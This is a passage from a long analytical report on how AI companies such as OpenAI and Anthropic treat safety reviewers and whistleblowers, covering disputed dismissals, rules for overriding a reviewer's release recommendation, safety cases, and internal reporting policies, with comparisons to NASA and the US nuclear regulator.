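*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They requested a reply by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

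The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Nothing indicates that these employees were among the three, or that OpenAI penalised them. But if the report is accurate, that kind of pressure makes outsiders more willing to believe that a later dismissal was a punishment.

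The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors won't have access to the company's Slack and can talk to only some of its staff. All three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give outside assessors access like an employee's. OpenAI could have had other reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets, so the terms are weak evidence about why it dismissed the researchers.

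OpenAI also told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter. This is weak evidence of its motives because, as thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. The three don't appear to have sued, so no court has yet had a reason to make the company produce its evidence.

### Earlier cases at OpenAI and Google

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He worked on controlling future AI systems, not on reviewing releases. He had earlier written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with board members. He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi summarises his account and warns that it is only one side of the story.

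Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had said the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than giving him a warning. If the company said that, it is far stronger evidence than timing, because it directly connects the concern he raised to the decision to dismiss him instead of warning him. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure. Without a recording or written record of the conversation, outsiders have to choose whom to believe.

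Timnit Gebru says Google fired her, but Google treated her departure as a resignation. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team, and in late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused them. Google refused, told her it accepted her resignation, and ended her employment immediately.

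Google then dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, in February 2021. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. News reports said she had been searching her messages for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. Both could be true. If so, an investigator would have to find out how Google treated other people who copied files for reasons less embarrassing to the company. Gebru and Mitchell were researchers and didn't review releases, although their paper criticised a kind of model that Google was already using.

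### Why a company may keep its evidence secret

A company sometimes can't defend a justified dismissal in public. If it dismissed someone for leaking a model's design, it can't prove that by publishing the design. If it dismissed someone for discrimination, the evidence may identify the colleague who complained. A company that publicly calls a former employee a thief may face a libel suit, and its lawyers will want to save the evidence for court. thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts that the company could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little.

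These reasons explain the company's silence towards the public better than its silence towards Wang. If the company believes she misused an email, she has already seen that email, so a letter specifying the allegation would reveal nothing new to her. She might publish the letter, but the company could leave out the email's contents. It could also show the full evidence to an independent investigator who agrees to keep it confidential and publish only a conclusion. An honest company has a good reason to do this, because its silence would otherwise look the same as that of a company with no evidence.

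### How an unexplained dismissal silences others

Other employees quickly draw conclusions from a dismissal, whether or not the company explains it. On 1 October, the day OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and before they had published their letter, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported the view that the dismissals were retaliation.

The reviewer in the earlier invented example illustrates the effect. She stood to lose $2 million and expected her leaders to override nine objections in ten. With those numbers, she objects only when the risk of harm is more than five times the chance that they punish her. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her leaders are vindictive and would punish one objection in ten, and an 80% chance that they are tolerant and would punish one in 100. Overall, she sees a 2.8% chance of punishment, so she objects if the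 risk of harm is above 14%.

Her company then dismisses an outspoken colleague and won't say why. She now thinks it is 60% likely that her leaders are vindictive. This raises her estimate of the chance of punishment to 6.4%, so she objects only if the risk of harm is above 32%. She approves a model with a 20% risk of serious harm, which she would have opposed a week earlier. She would do this even if the colleague had leaked secrets, because she has no way of knowing.

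A dismissal does more harm when colleagues don't know which rule was broken. If a company says that it dismissed someone for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), her colleagues can avoid copying weights and otherwise carry on as before. If it says only "breach of trust", they have to guess what to avoid, and nervous employees will avoid everything she was known for. At OpenAI, that could include talking to outside assessors. Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

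The evidence that this has happened at OpenAI is suggestive but second-hand. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But dismissals elsewhere in the industry have worried people before. VentureBeat's *more openai researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn* reproduces a June 2024 letter by current and former employees of leading AI companies. Some signatories wrote that they feared retaliation because of earlier cases, and several signed anonymously.

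A company can't avoid this problem by never dismissing anyone who criticises it. If safety staff could leak without being punished, executives would stop telling them about new models, and reviewers can't assess a model they don't know about. Enforcing a confidentiality rule can therefore protect access for the reviewers who follow it. Enforcement works much better if everyone knew the rule beforehand and the company can persuade them that it would have dismissed a supporter of the launch for the same breach.

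### What the publicised cases leave out

We can't estimate how common retaliation is from these disputes, or from the lists of famous whistleblowers, because both include only cases that reached the news. The disputes also leave out the people an investigator would most want to compare with the dismissed employees. Suppose that over several years a company catches 20 outspoken employees and 100 quiet ones mishandling information, and treats the two groups alike by dismissing 10% of each. If newspapers cover the two outspoken employees it dismissed but not the ten quiet ones, readers will think the company dismisses only its critics. The coverage would be the same if the company had dismissed those two critics and none of the quiet employees, but then the readers' suspicion would be reasonable.

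## Setting up the reviewer's post and the rules for an override

After a company dismisses a reviewer, outsiders may never learn whether her advice was the reason. It is easier to decide in advance who controls her job and what leaders must do before releasing a model against her recommendation. These rules can prevent someone who wants a launch from having the power both to reject the reviewer's advice and to punish her for it, though they don't guarantee that she will speak up or be right.

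### Who appoints, pays and removes the reviewer

The head of the product team is the most convenient boss for a reviewer because he knows the model, sees her work every week and can fix a fault the day she finds it. But he is also responsible for the launch date, so he has a reason to choose a reviewer who won't delay it.

The chief executive is accountable for disasters as well as delays, and he can make every team wait for the review. But he usually makes the release decision too, so a reviewer who opposes him depends on his goodwill to keep her job.

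A board committee can protect the reviewer from both of them. But its members usually work part-time and may not be able to tell a good biosecurity tester from a mediocre one.

These powers can be divided. The head of safety could propose candidates, and the board committee could appoint the reviewer, set her pay and have the sole power to remove her. The chief executive could ask for her removal, but only with written reasons, which she could answer before the committee decided. A single three-year term would also protect her better than the renewable one-year terms of OpenAI's advisory group, because she would have no reappointment to worry about. After her term she would return to an ordinary job, perhaps under someone whose launch she had delayed, so the committee should approve her pay and duties for a further year.

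The committee also needs a say over smaller penalties. If it controls only dismissals, an angry manager can still cut off the reviewer's access to new models or leave her out of launch meetings.

The company should still be able to act on real misconduct. If it suspects the reviewer of leaking, it can suspend her access immediately, and a deputy whom the committee chose in advance takes over. Any negative recommendation she has already made should stand until the deputy has reviewed the evidence, so that suspending her doesn't in itself allow the launch to proceed.

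A common objection is that independent reviewers lose touch with the technology. OpenAI reorganised its safety work in July 2026 partly for this reason. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* relays a Wired report that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was important to integrate safety work with model development and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. (The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team dates from the same month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

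Chen is right that a reviewer who first sees a model two weeks before launch won't know which odd results appeared during training, or which tests the researchers distrust. But a reviewer can attend the research meetings and read the training logs even if a board committee decides her pay. Allegiance is the harder problem, since people tend to favour the side they work for even when they try to be impartial. A company could put one reviewer who has followed the model from the start alongside two who haven't.

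A committee can also have its own technical knowledge. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined the committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Two experts can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense, even though they can't repeat a whole release review.

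### Keeping pay separate from launch dates

The company should exclude reviewers from any bonus that depends on a launch, revenue or user numbers. It can reward them for finishing their reviews and for results that hold up when someone else repeats the test, whatever they recommended. The manager who rates them shouldn't receive a launch bonus either, because he could pass the pressure to launch on to them.

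Equity is harder to deal with. The company could replace a reviewer's future share grants with cash, which would stop her stake from growing. But she would still have her old shares, and at a fast-growing company good candidates might refuse a post that came with no new ones. Once the company is publicly traded, an automatic plan could sell her shares in small, regular amounts, so that less of her wealth depended on any one release. A private company could buy back some of her shares at the price in its latest funding round.

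The company could also protect her unvested shares. If it removed her within two years of a negative recommendation, the shares would keep vesting on their original dates unless the committee found serious misconduct. This would remove the most expensive threat against her. It would also give a reviewer who wanted to leave a reason to provoke her own dismissal, since she could earn a salary elsewhere while the shares vested. Limiting the continued vesting to one year would weaken that incentive, but a reviewer with $2 million vesting evenly over four years would then keep only $500,000.

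OpenAI has proposed changing the incentives of the people whose work is reviewed. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, its September 2026 training guidelines make senior research leaders accountable for a training run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and include this in their performance reviews. This gives a research leader a personal reason to want sound safeguards, but if her rating falls with every incident, she also has a reason to report fewer of them. Rating her on how quickly she reports and fixes problems would be safer.

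### When a reviewer should stand aside

A reviewer should stand aside, or recuse herself, if her stake in a particular release goes well beyond what every employee has. That would normally include anyone who:

- built or trained the model, or designed the safeguard under review, in the past year;
- would earn a bonus from the launch;
- reports to the person responsible for the launch, or is negotiating for a job with that team or a competitor;
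- has a partner or close relative in any of these positions.

Owning company shares can't automatically disqualify a reviewer, because there might be nobody left to do the review. She can tell the committee how much she holds, and it can ask her to stand aside if the amount is unusually large compared with her other wealth. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for embedded outside assessors, and OpenAI could apply similar rules to its own staff.

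Recusal can also be a way to get rid of a critic. A product head might say that someone who opposed the last model has already made up her mind about this one. The committee should therefore decide who stands aside, and an earlier negative recommendation shouldn't count as a conflict of interest.

Sometimes only the person who built a safeguard understands it. She can still explain it, answer questions and correct factual mistakes, but someone else, from outside the company if necessary, should write the recommendation.

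### One reviewer or several

A single reviewer can decide quickly, and everyone knows whose judgment it was, but she is easy to pressure and may miss something. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting a serious fault and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound model. If a company uses three reviewers who judge independently and stops a release whenever one objects, it catches the fault 97% of the time but also stops 27% of sound models. If it stops only when at least two object, it catches the fault 78% of the time and stops 3% of sound models.

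These figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. In practice, reviewers read the same test results and may have learned the same methods, so having three will help less than calculated. It will help even less if they discuss the release before each has formed a judgment. If the others then follow the most senior reviewer, the company gets only one independent opinion.

Each reviewer should write a recommendation before conferring with the others. Reviewers can change their minds afterwards, and often should, but the original versions stay on file. A reasonable rule would be that one objection leads to more testing and two lead to a negative recommendation. A lone objector could still send her opinion to the committee, since she may be the only one who knows about the danger.

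### Advice, a hold or a veto

If a negative recommendation is only advice, a leader can take account of things the reviewers don't know and remains responsible for the result, but can also ignore the recommendation. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe how Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Axon then paused the project, so resigning had some effect, but the members could do it only once.

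A veto would be much harder to ignore. thezvi has long favoured vetoes at many levels of an AI company, and argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the board and technical staff should have them as well as senior executives. This would make it harder for one careless or frightened person to let a dangerous model through, but it would also stop more sound models. If four people each wrongly block 5% of sound models, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block nearly 19%.

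A veto can also reward excessive caution. The company can reduce this problem by making the reviewer state what harm she expects, how likely it is and what evidence would change her mind. A limited release will sometimes show whether she was right, and the committee can record her false alarms as well as the dangers she missed.

A hold is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. Under a hold, a negative recommendation stops the release until the company has completed a set override procedure. The chief executive can still go ahead, but not immediately. For the most dangerous models, such as those at OpenAI's Critical level, a stricter rule could let only the board committee lift the hold.

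### The steps of an override

The company first saves the exact model, the criteria, the raw results and the reviewers' drafts in storage that nobody can edit. OpenAI has recommended write-once storage for records of its AI agents' activity, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and the same technology would work for a release review. People can add evidence later, with their names and the date.

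Freezing also prevents managers from repeating a test until they like the result. Suppose the limit is two successful attacks in 100, and a model's true rate is 3%. The model should fail, but it will pass by luck about 42% of the time. If managers can run the test three times and report only the best result, the model will pass about 80% of the time. The record should therefore include every run.

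The reviewers then file their opinions before any leader states a preference. They will still know that the company has set a launch date, but they don't need to hear the chief executive's reaction to the results before they write their opinions.

If the person deciding on the release overrides the reviewers, he signs a written explanation in his own name. He has to say whether he thinks they are wrong about the risk or accepts their estimate and is taking the risk anyway, and what would make him withdraw the model. OpenAI already requires a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including conditions under which that justification might stop being valid. But its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require a named person to answer a dissenting reviewer.

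Lawyers may dislike signed overrides because they would be damaging evidence after an accident. That risk is partly why having to sign should make an executive more careful. It also gives the executive a reason to persuade reviewers to change their advice to avoid signing an override, so the company should keep a record of the reviewers' original advice.

The reviewers' dissent goes to the board committee unedited, at the same time as the override. The committee can't correct management's mistakes if it sees only what management sends, and Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors rely on information from management.

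OpenAI's committee has some access of its own. After releasing its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI said the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and meet representatives of the safety teams. It would help to know who chooses them. The advisory group's role was originally broader. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, created the group to help both the leadership and the board, and Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight* reported that its recommendations would go to both. Under the April 2025 version, they go to Leadership, while the committee gets "visibility into processes".

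A company can fix this with little effort. The reviewers send their own dissent, in two pages with the full evidence attached, so that busy directors can read it. The committee gets a numbered list of all release reviews, so it will notice if one never arrives. It also meets the reviewers without their managers a few times a year, even when nothing seems wrong.

Finally, the reviewers need time to appeal before the release. Two working days to appeal and five for the committee to decide would usually be enough. The company needs an exception for cases where waiting is dangerous, such as when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, but a competitor's launch shouldn't qualify.

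### How NASA and the nuclear regulator handle dissent

NASA created its present system of technical authorities after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which work alongside its projects but have a separate chain of command that leads to the top of the agency.

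A project manager can't waive the requirements that a technical authority controls. When a decision leaves a risk to people's safety, the authority has to agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager has to accept it, and the people who would bear it have to consent. An AI company can adopt the first two conditions, but it can't get consent from everyone a released model might harm.

Anyone on a NASA project can also file a formal dissent. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their different positions and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator. Writing down the agreed facts helps a senior manager see what the two sides disagree about.

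The system had a public test in June 2006. Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, its head of safety, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank, as it had with Columbia. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overrode them, explaining that he thought the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but didn't appeal, also because the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery returned safely.

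Neither man seems to have suffered for it. Scolese later became NASA's acting administrator, and O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011. But they were among the most senior people in the agency and their objections were public, so their treatment shows little about what happens to a junior engineer who objects. The safe return also doesn't show that Griffin had judged the risk correctly, because even a launch with a 10% chance of disaster usually succeeds.

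The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a differing professional opinion programme since 1980. An employee who disagrees with an established decision can submit a written opinion. A small panel reviews it, usually with one member the employee nominated, and a senior manager decides. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets employees object to a document before their managers approve it.

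The programme can be slow. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that the plant didn't meet its licence conditions on earthquakes. The agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014, and the plant ran throughout. A 14-month procedure may suit a long technical dispute about a power station, but an AI model could be obsolete by the time the panel reported.

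The evidence on how the NRC treats dissenters is less reassuring than the 2006 NASA case. The agency's 2018 study of reprisal described employees who believed that raising differing views had cost them good appraisals, assignments or promotions. The study didn't establish that managers had punished them. But some employees evidently weren't convinced that it was safe to use their formal right to dissent, even with a ban on retaliation. An AI company that copies the forms should also track what happens to the people who fill them in.

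NASA's approach suits a release review better because the disagreement goes up to someone who can stop the launch. The NRC's programme lets the dissenter choose one of the people who will judge her argument, and that right is worth adding to NASA's approach.

### An invented release in May 2027

Suppose an AI company wants to launch a model on 27 May 2027. The main worry is that the model could help people make biological weapons.

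| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The company sets the limit at two successes in 100 expert attacks and sets aside the exact model it wants to release |
| 14 May | The testers finish. Six attacks have succeeded, and the company freezes the evidence |
| 17 May | Three reviewers file separate opinions. Two oppose the release, and one would allow it for vetted customers |
| 18 May | The reviewers confer and make a negative recommendation, which puts the release on hold |
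| 19–21 May | The head of product argues that four of the six attacks obtained only textbook answers. An outside expert who doesn't know the launch date agrees about two |
| 24 May | The chief executive overrides the reviewers in writing, and their dissent goes to the board committee |
| 25 May | The reviewers appeal |
| 28 May | The committee hears the reviewers and the chief executive separately |
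| 2 June | The committee allows a release to vetted customers, but requires a better filter before a public one |
| 3 June | The company launches the model for vetted customers |
| 28 June | With the new filter, three of 300 new attacks succeed |
| 1 July | The company releases the model to the public |

The expert acknowledged that the head of product was partly right, but four successes were still twice the limit. The chief executive's written reasons were that the remaining attacks needed rare skills and that a competitor already offered a similar model. The committee found these reasons convincing for customers whose identity the company had checked, but not for the public.

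The testers used 300 attacks in June because 100 had been too few. A model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 20% chance of passing with 300 attacks, compared with 42% with 100.

The procedure delayed the limited launch by a week and the public one by five. The company spent most of that time improving the filter. If the reviewers had accepted the chief executive's reasons and not appealed, the company could have launched on 27 May as planned. It could have avoided even the one-week delay by leaving more time between the end of testing and the launch.

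In December, the committee should compare the three reviewers' pay, duties and access with those of similar colleagues. If the two who opposed the release have had no important work since June, the committee should ask their managers why.

### What it would cost leaders to break a promise

Many executives promise to listen to their safety staff. The promise has some value if they mean it, but it is hard to show that they have broken it, because they can listen carefully and still do what they had already planned. A rule constrains executives only if it stops a release they want to go ahead with.

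A useful check is to ask what happens if he does nothing. A rule OpenAI introduced in August 2026 passes this check because doubt leads to a stop. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule covers training and testing rather than release decisions, but a hold on release works the same way.

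By contrast, US government agencies advised companies in voluntary guidance in October 2026 to start or resume training, tests or deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This usefully makes leaders responsible for the decision, but it can't restrain a leader who is easily satisfied.

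| Commitment | Cost of breaking it | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| "We listen to our reviewers" | Almost none, because nobody can prove it | Nothing |
| A published safety framework | Bad publicity, and possibly a legal penalty | Often a new version from the same leaders |
| A hold that only the board committee can lift | Staff would have to help break a written rule, and directors could dismiss the executive | The committee's consent |
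| A contract protecting the reviewer's shares | She could sue | Her consent |

Anthropic's pledge to pause shows why the last column matters. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

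Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If the most careful company stops by itself, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic also changed the policy openly instead of keeping a promise it expected to break. But the pledge was most valuable in this situation, when keeping it would mean falling behind. Removing it drew criticism, yet nine months later investors bought Anthropic's shares at $83 each, so it can't have hurt the company very much.

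The change also weakens a reviewer's argument. Under the old policy, she could say that the safeguards were inadequate and that the company had promised to pause. Now her leaders can reply that a competitor is too close, and she probably knows less about that than they do.

Anthropic may still choose to wait. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it decided this independently of any safety incidents. This is evidence that its leaders will sometimes accept a delay when no rule requires it, but a reviewer can't infer from it whether they will accept the next one.

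Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk, but that its April 2025 framework allowed it to consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. This comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and the new framework still requires strong safeguards. But the old limit lasted less than 18 months, and the leaders it was supposed to restrain could replace it. Under the April 2025 framework, the advisory group makes a recommendation on any change, and Leadership decides.

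OpenAI's newer framework makes changes more visible. OpenAI has to present material updates to the board's committee and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Because the framework also serves as the one that Californian law requires, breaking it could bring a fine. But the company could still weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change a few weeks later. A simple addition would prevent this by applying any weaker rule only to models whose review began after the company had published it.

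Some promises fail because people disagree about what they meant. When critics said that OpenAI's November pilot fell short of Altman's pledge to give outside assessors employee-level access, the company replied that the field had no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors had no way to hold Altman to the wording of his pledge.

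A rule also needs a trigger that other people can check. InfoCom describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That would also be a good standard for his own committee's decisions.

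David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued that the problem went deeper than specific rules. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him and adds that determined people can get around any rule. They are right that a leader could follow every step of an override procedure and still appoint timid reviewers. But a company's culture can change when a few people leave, and outsiders can't easily inspect it, whereas a hold with dated documents at least leaves evidence of how the leader behaved.

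### Safety cases as a condition of release

Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, the structured arguments that Wang worked on at OpenAI. Each safety case covers a particular use, because a model could be safe enough for 200 vetted laboratories but much too dangerous for the public.

If a company makes a safety case a condition of release, the people who want to launch have to show that the model is safe enough, and the reviewer doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. If the evidence on an important point is inconclusive, the safety case has a gap, and the release waits until someone fills it.

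OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for training on 28 September 2026. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

The guidelines include a good way to encourage disagreement. After the team finishes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond, as 卜 explains. Criticising the plan takes less courage when it is the colleague's assigned job. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board's committee can see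 the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

This constrains OpenAI if the company follows it, because one person's refusal can stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company had begun putting the recommendations into practice. But the veto holders are all executives who depend on the chief executive for their jobs. A head of safety who reports to a vice president of research may also hesitate to stop that vice president's project. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or public deployment.

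Extending the proposal to releases would be fairly simple. The product team would write the safety case, and the reviewers would judge it. The board committee, rather than the product team, would choose who wrote the dissent report. If the case was incomplete, the release would go on hold, and the chief executive would have to use the override procedure to lift the hold.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A team that has spent a year building an AI model could easily make a similar mistake.

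AI makes this harder, since a new model may fail in ways nobody has thought of. thezvi praises OpenAI's guidelines but worries that they rely on listing risks, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues also say that more work is needed before safety cases can substantially inform decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments, and it is hard to know whether an argument is defensible until a capable person has tried to defeat it. The company should therefore give the dissent report's author enough time and computing power to run her own tests, and judge her work by how hard she looked for problems, even if she finds none.

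## Running internal reporting channels and confidentiality rules

An override procedure works only if people follow it. A reviewer may discover that someone rewrote her recommendation, that the board committee never received it, or that her manager took her off the next release because of it. She then needs to complain to someone who wasn't involved and doesn't work for anyone who was.

### From a complaint to an answer

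A reviewer might write on 14 May that a model's safeguards had failed, then find on 20 May that the chief executive's copy calls them "adequate with monitoring". She should have a choice of people to report this to, because any one of them could have changed the text. Whoever takes the complaint should give her a dated receipt and secure both versions of the document before the people she has named hear about it.

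An employee's complaint that someone altered her text can fail at once if the recipient misclassifies it as a disagreement about risk. Someone will politely explain the decision to her, and nobody will investigate who edited the file. She can make this less likely by leaving her opinion of the model out of the complaint. Anyone can check whether her text changed between two dates without deciding who was right about the safeguards.

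A hotline can hide the identity of one of 500 employees who might have seen a false invoice, but not that of one of three release reviewers. If two of the reviewers opposed the release and only one kept her original draft, their manager can work out who complained without tracing the report. The person who receives complaints should tell her this before she decides whether to go ahead. That person can still promise confidentiality, meaning that only a few people learn who she is and the company keeps a list of them.

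The company can also open some inquiries at random, so that an inquiry doesn't reveal that someone complained. Suppose reviewers complain about one release in ten, and the board committee also looks into a fifth of the releases that nobody complained about. When a manager hears of an inquiry, there is only a 36% chance that anyone complained. Random inquiries no longer hide a complaint if the investigator asks about something only one person knew. To detect altered text, the committee's staff could compare every reviewer's original with the version the leaders received, so that nobody would have to complain.

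The investigator shouldn't report to anyone the complaint is about. If the complaint is about the chief executive, the head of compliance shouldn't investigate, because the chief executive controls their job and budget. The committee should hire someone from outside instead. An outside law firm may not be neutral either, since it may want more work from the company, just as Gujarat's auditors wanted more work from the factories they audited.

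While the investigation runs, managers should need the committee's consent to dismiss the reviewer, reassign her or cut off her access. Otherwise, a reviewer dismissed in June might win her case in August, after her visa has run out. An employee who expects to lose her job could abuse this rule by complaining first. To guard against this, the committee can review the managers' evidence and allow the dismissal if they gathered it before she complained and would have dismissed anyone else for the same conduct.

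The company should then tell her which facts the investigator confirmed and what it will do about them, even if it keeps another employee's punishment private. If the model launches next week, an answer in a month is too late. A credible complaint that someone altered a recommendation should therefore pause the release until somebody has compared the two versions, which might take an hour.

She should also be able to send her complaint straight to the board committee, as she can with a dissent, so that a compliance officer can't soften it first. Directors don't have time for every dispute about a test, so the company could limit this right to complaints about altered findings, missing dissents and retaliation.

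Finally, someone has to follow her career long enough to catch a delayed penalty. Raises, bonuses and new share grants often come once a year, so the committee could compare hers with those of similar colleagues after six, 12 and 24 months. Asking her whether she has suffered isn't enough, because she may not know that a manager left her off a shortlist.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI (2026) last revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy handles misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently, and a reviewer needs to know the difference before reporting anything.

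Misconduct includes retaliation and intentional breaches of OpenAI's safety policies. In misconduct cases, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. AI safety concerns include weak safeguards, gaps in launch procedures and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. The compliance team and relevant experts review these concerns by checking whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review isn't a formal investigation.

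That is a reasonable way to handle an honest disagreement, since compliance officers shouldn't decide how dangerous a virus is. But a reviewer whose chief executive has overruled her will probably learn only that the right person made the decision. If someone deliberately altered her findings, she should report misconduct as well as a safety concern, because otherwise nobody may investigate the alteration.

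Anthropic has published a narrower policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has assessed both companies' policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
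| What they may report | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives the report | Managers, HR, legal, security or compliance; compliance runs the anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, through an outside company's anonymous service |
| Who investigates | Usually compliance, employee relations or security; compliance reviews safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by default |
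| What the company promises | No retaliation; for misconduct, a target of two business days for a receipt and an update within 30 days | No retaliation, and a way to report anonymously |
| What AIWI found missing | Clearly enforceable rights, and clear separation from executives, HR and lawyers | Other misconduct and breaches of law, which come under unpublished policies |

OpenAI defines retaliation fairly broadly, to include dismissal, reducing someone's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a manager could use as a pretext. The investigator has to decide whether the feedback was honest, and then reports the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but doesn't promise to check that manager for them.

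OpenAI's policy also provides little follow-up. For retaliation and some other complaints, OpenAI "may" contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, which could be months before her next pay review. The policy has no general rule pausing dismissals during an investigation. In India, someone who reports sexual harassment can request a different manager, a different workplace or leave during the inquiry, and OpenAI could offer a reviewer the same options.

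The October 2024 version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the anonymous line. The main text of the current policy omits that ban and instead assures reporters that OpenAI can't access the metadata that would identify them. The old ban was more useful for a team of three, because colleagues would guess who wrote a report from its contents.

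AIWI's doubt about enforceability applies to most employers. AIWI explains that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights unless the company expressly grants them, and that American technology firms typically keep the right to dismiss people at will. It also notes that OpenAI has not ruled out using legal privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of court.

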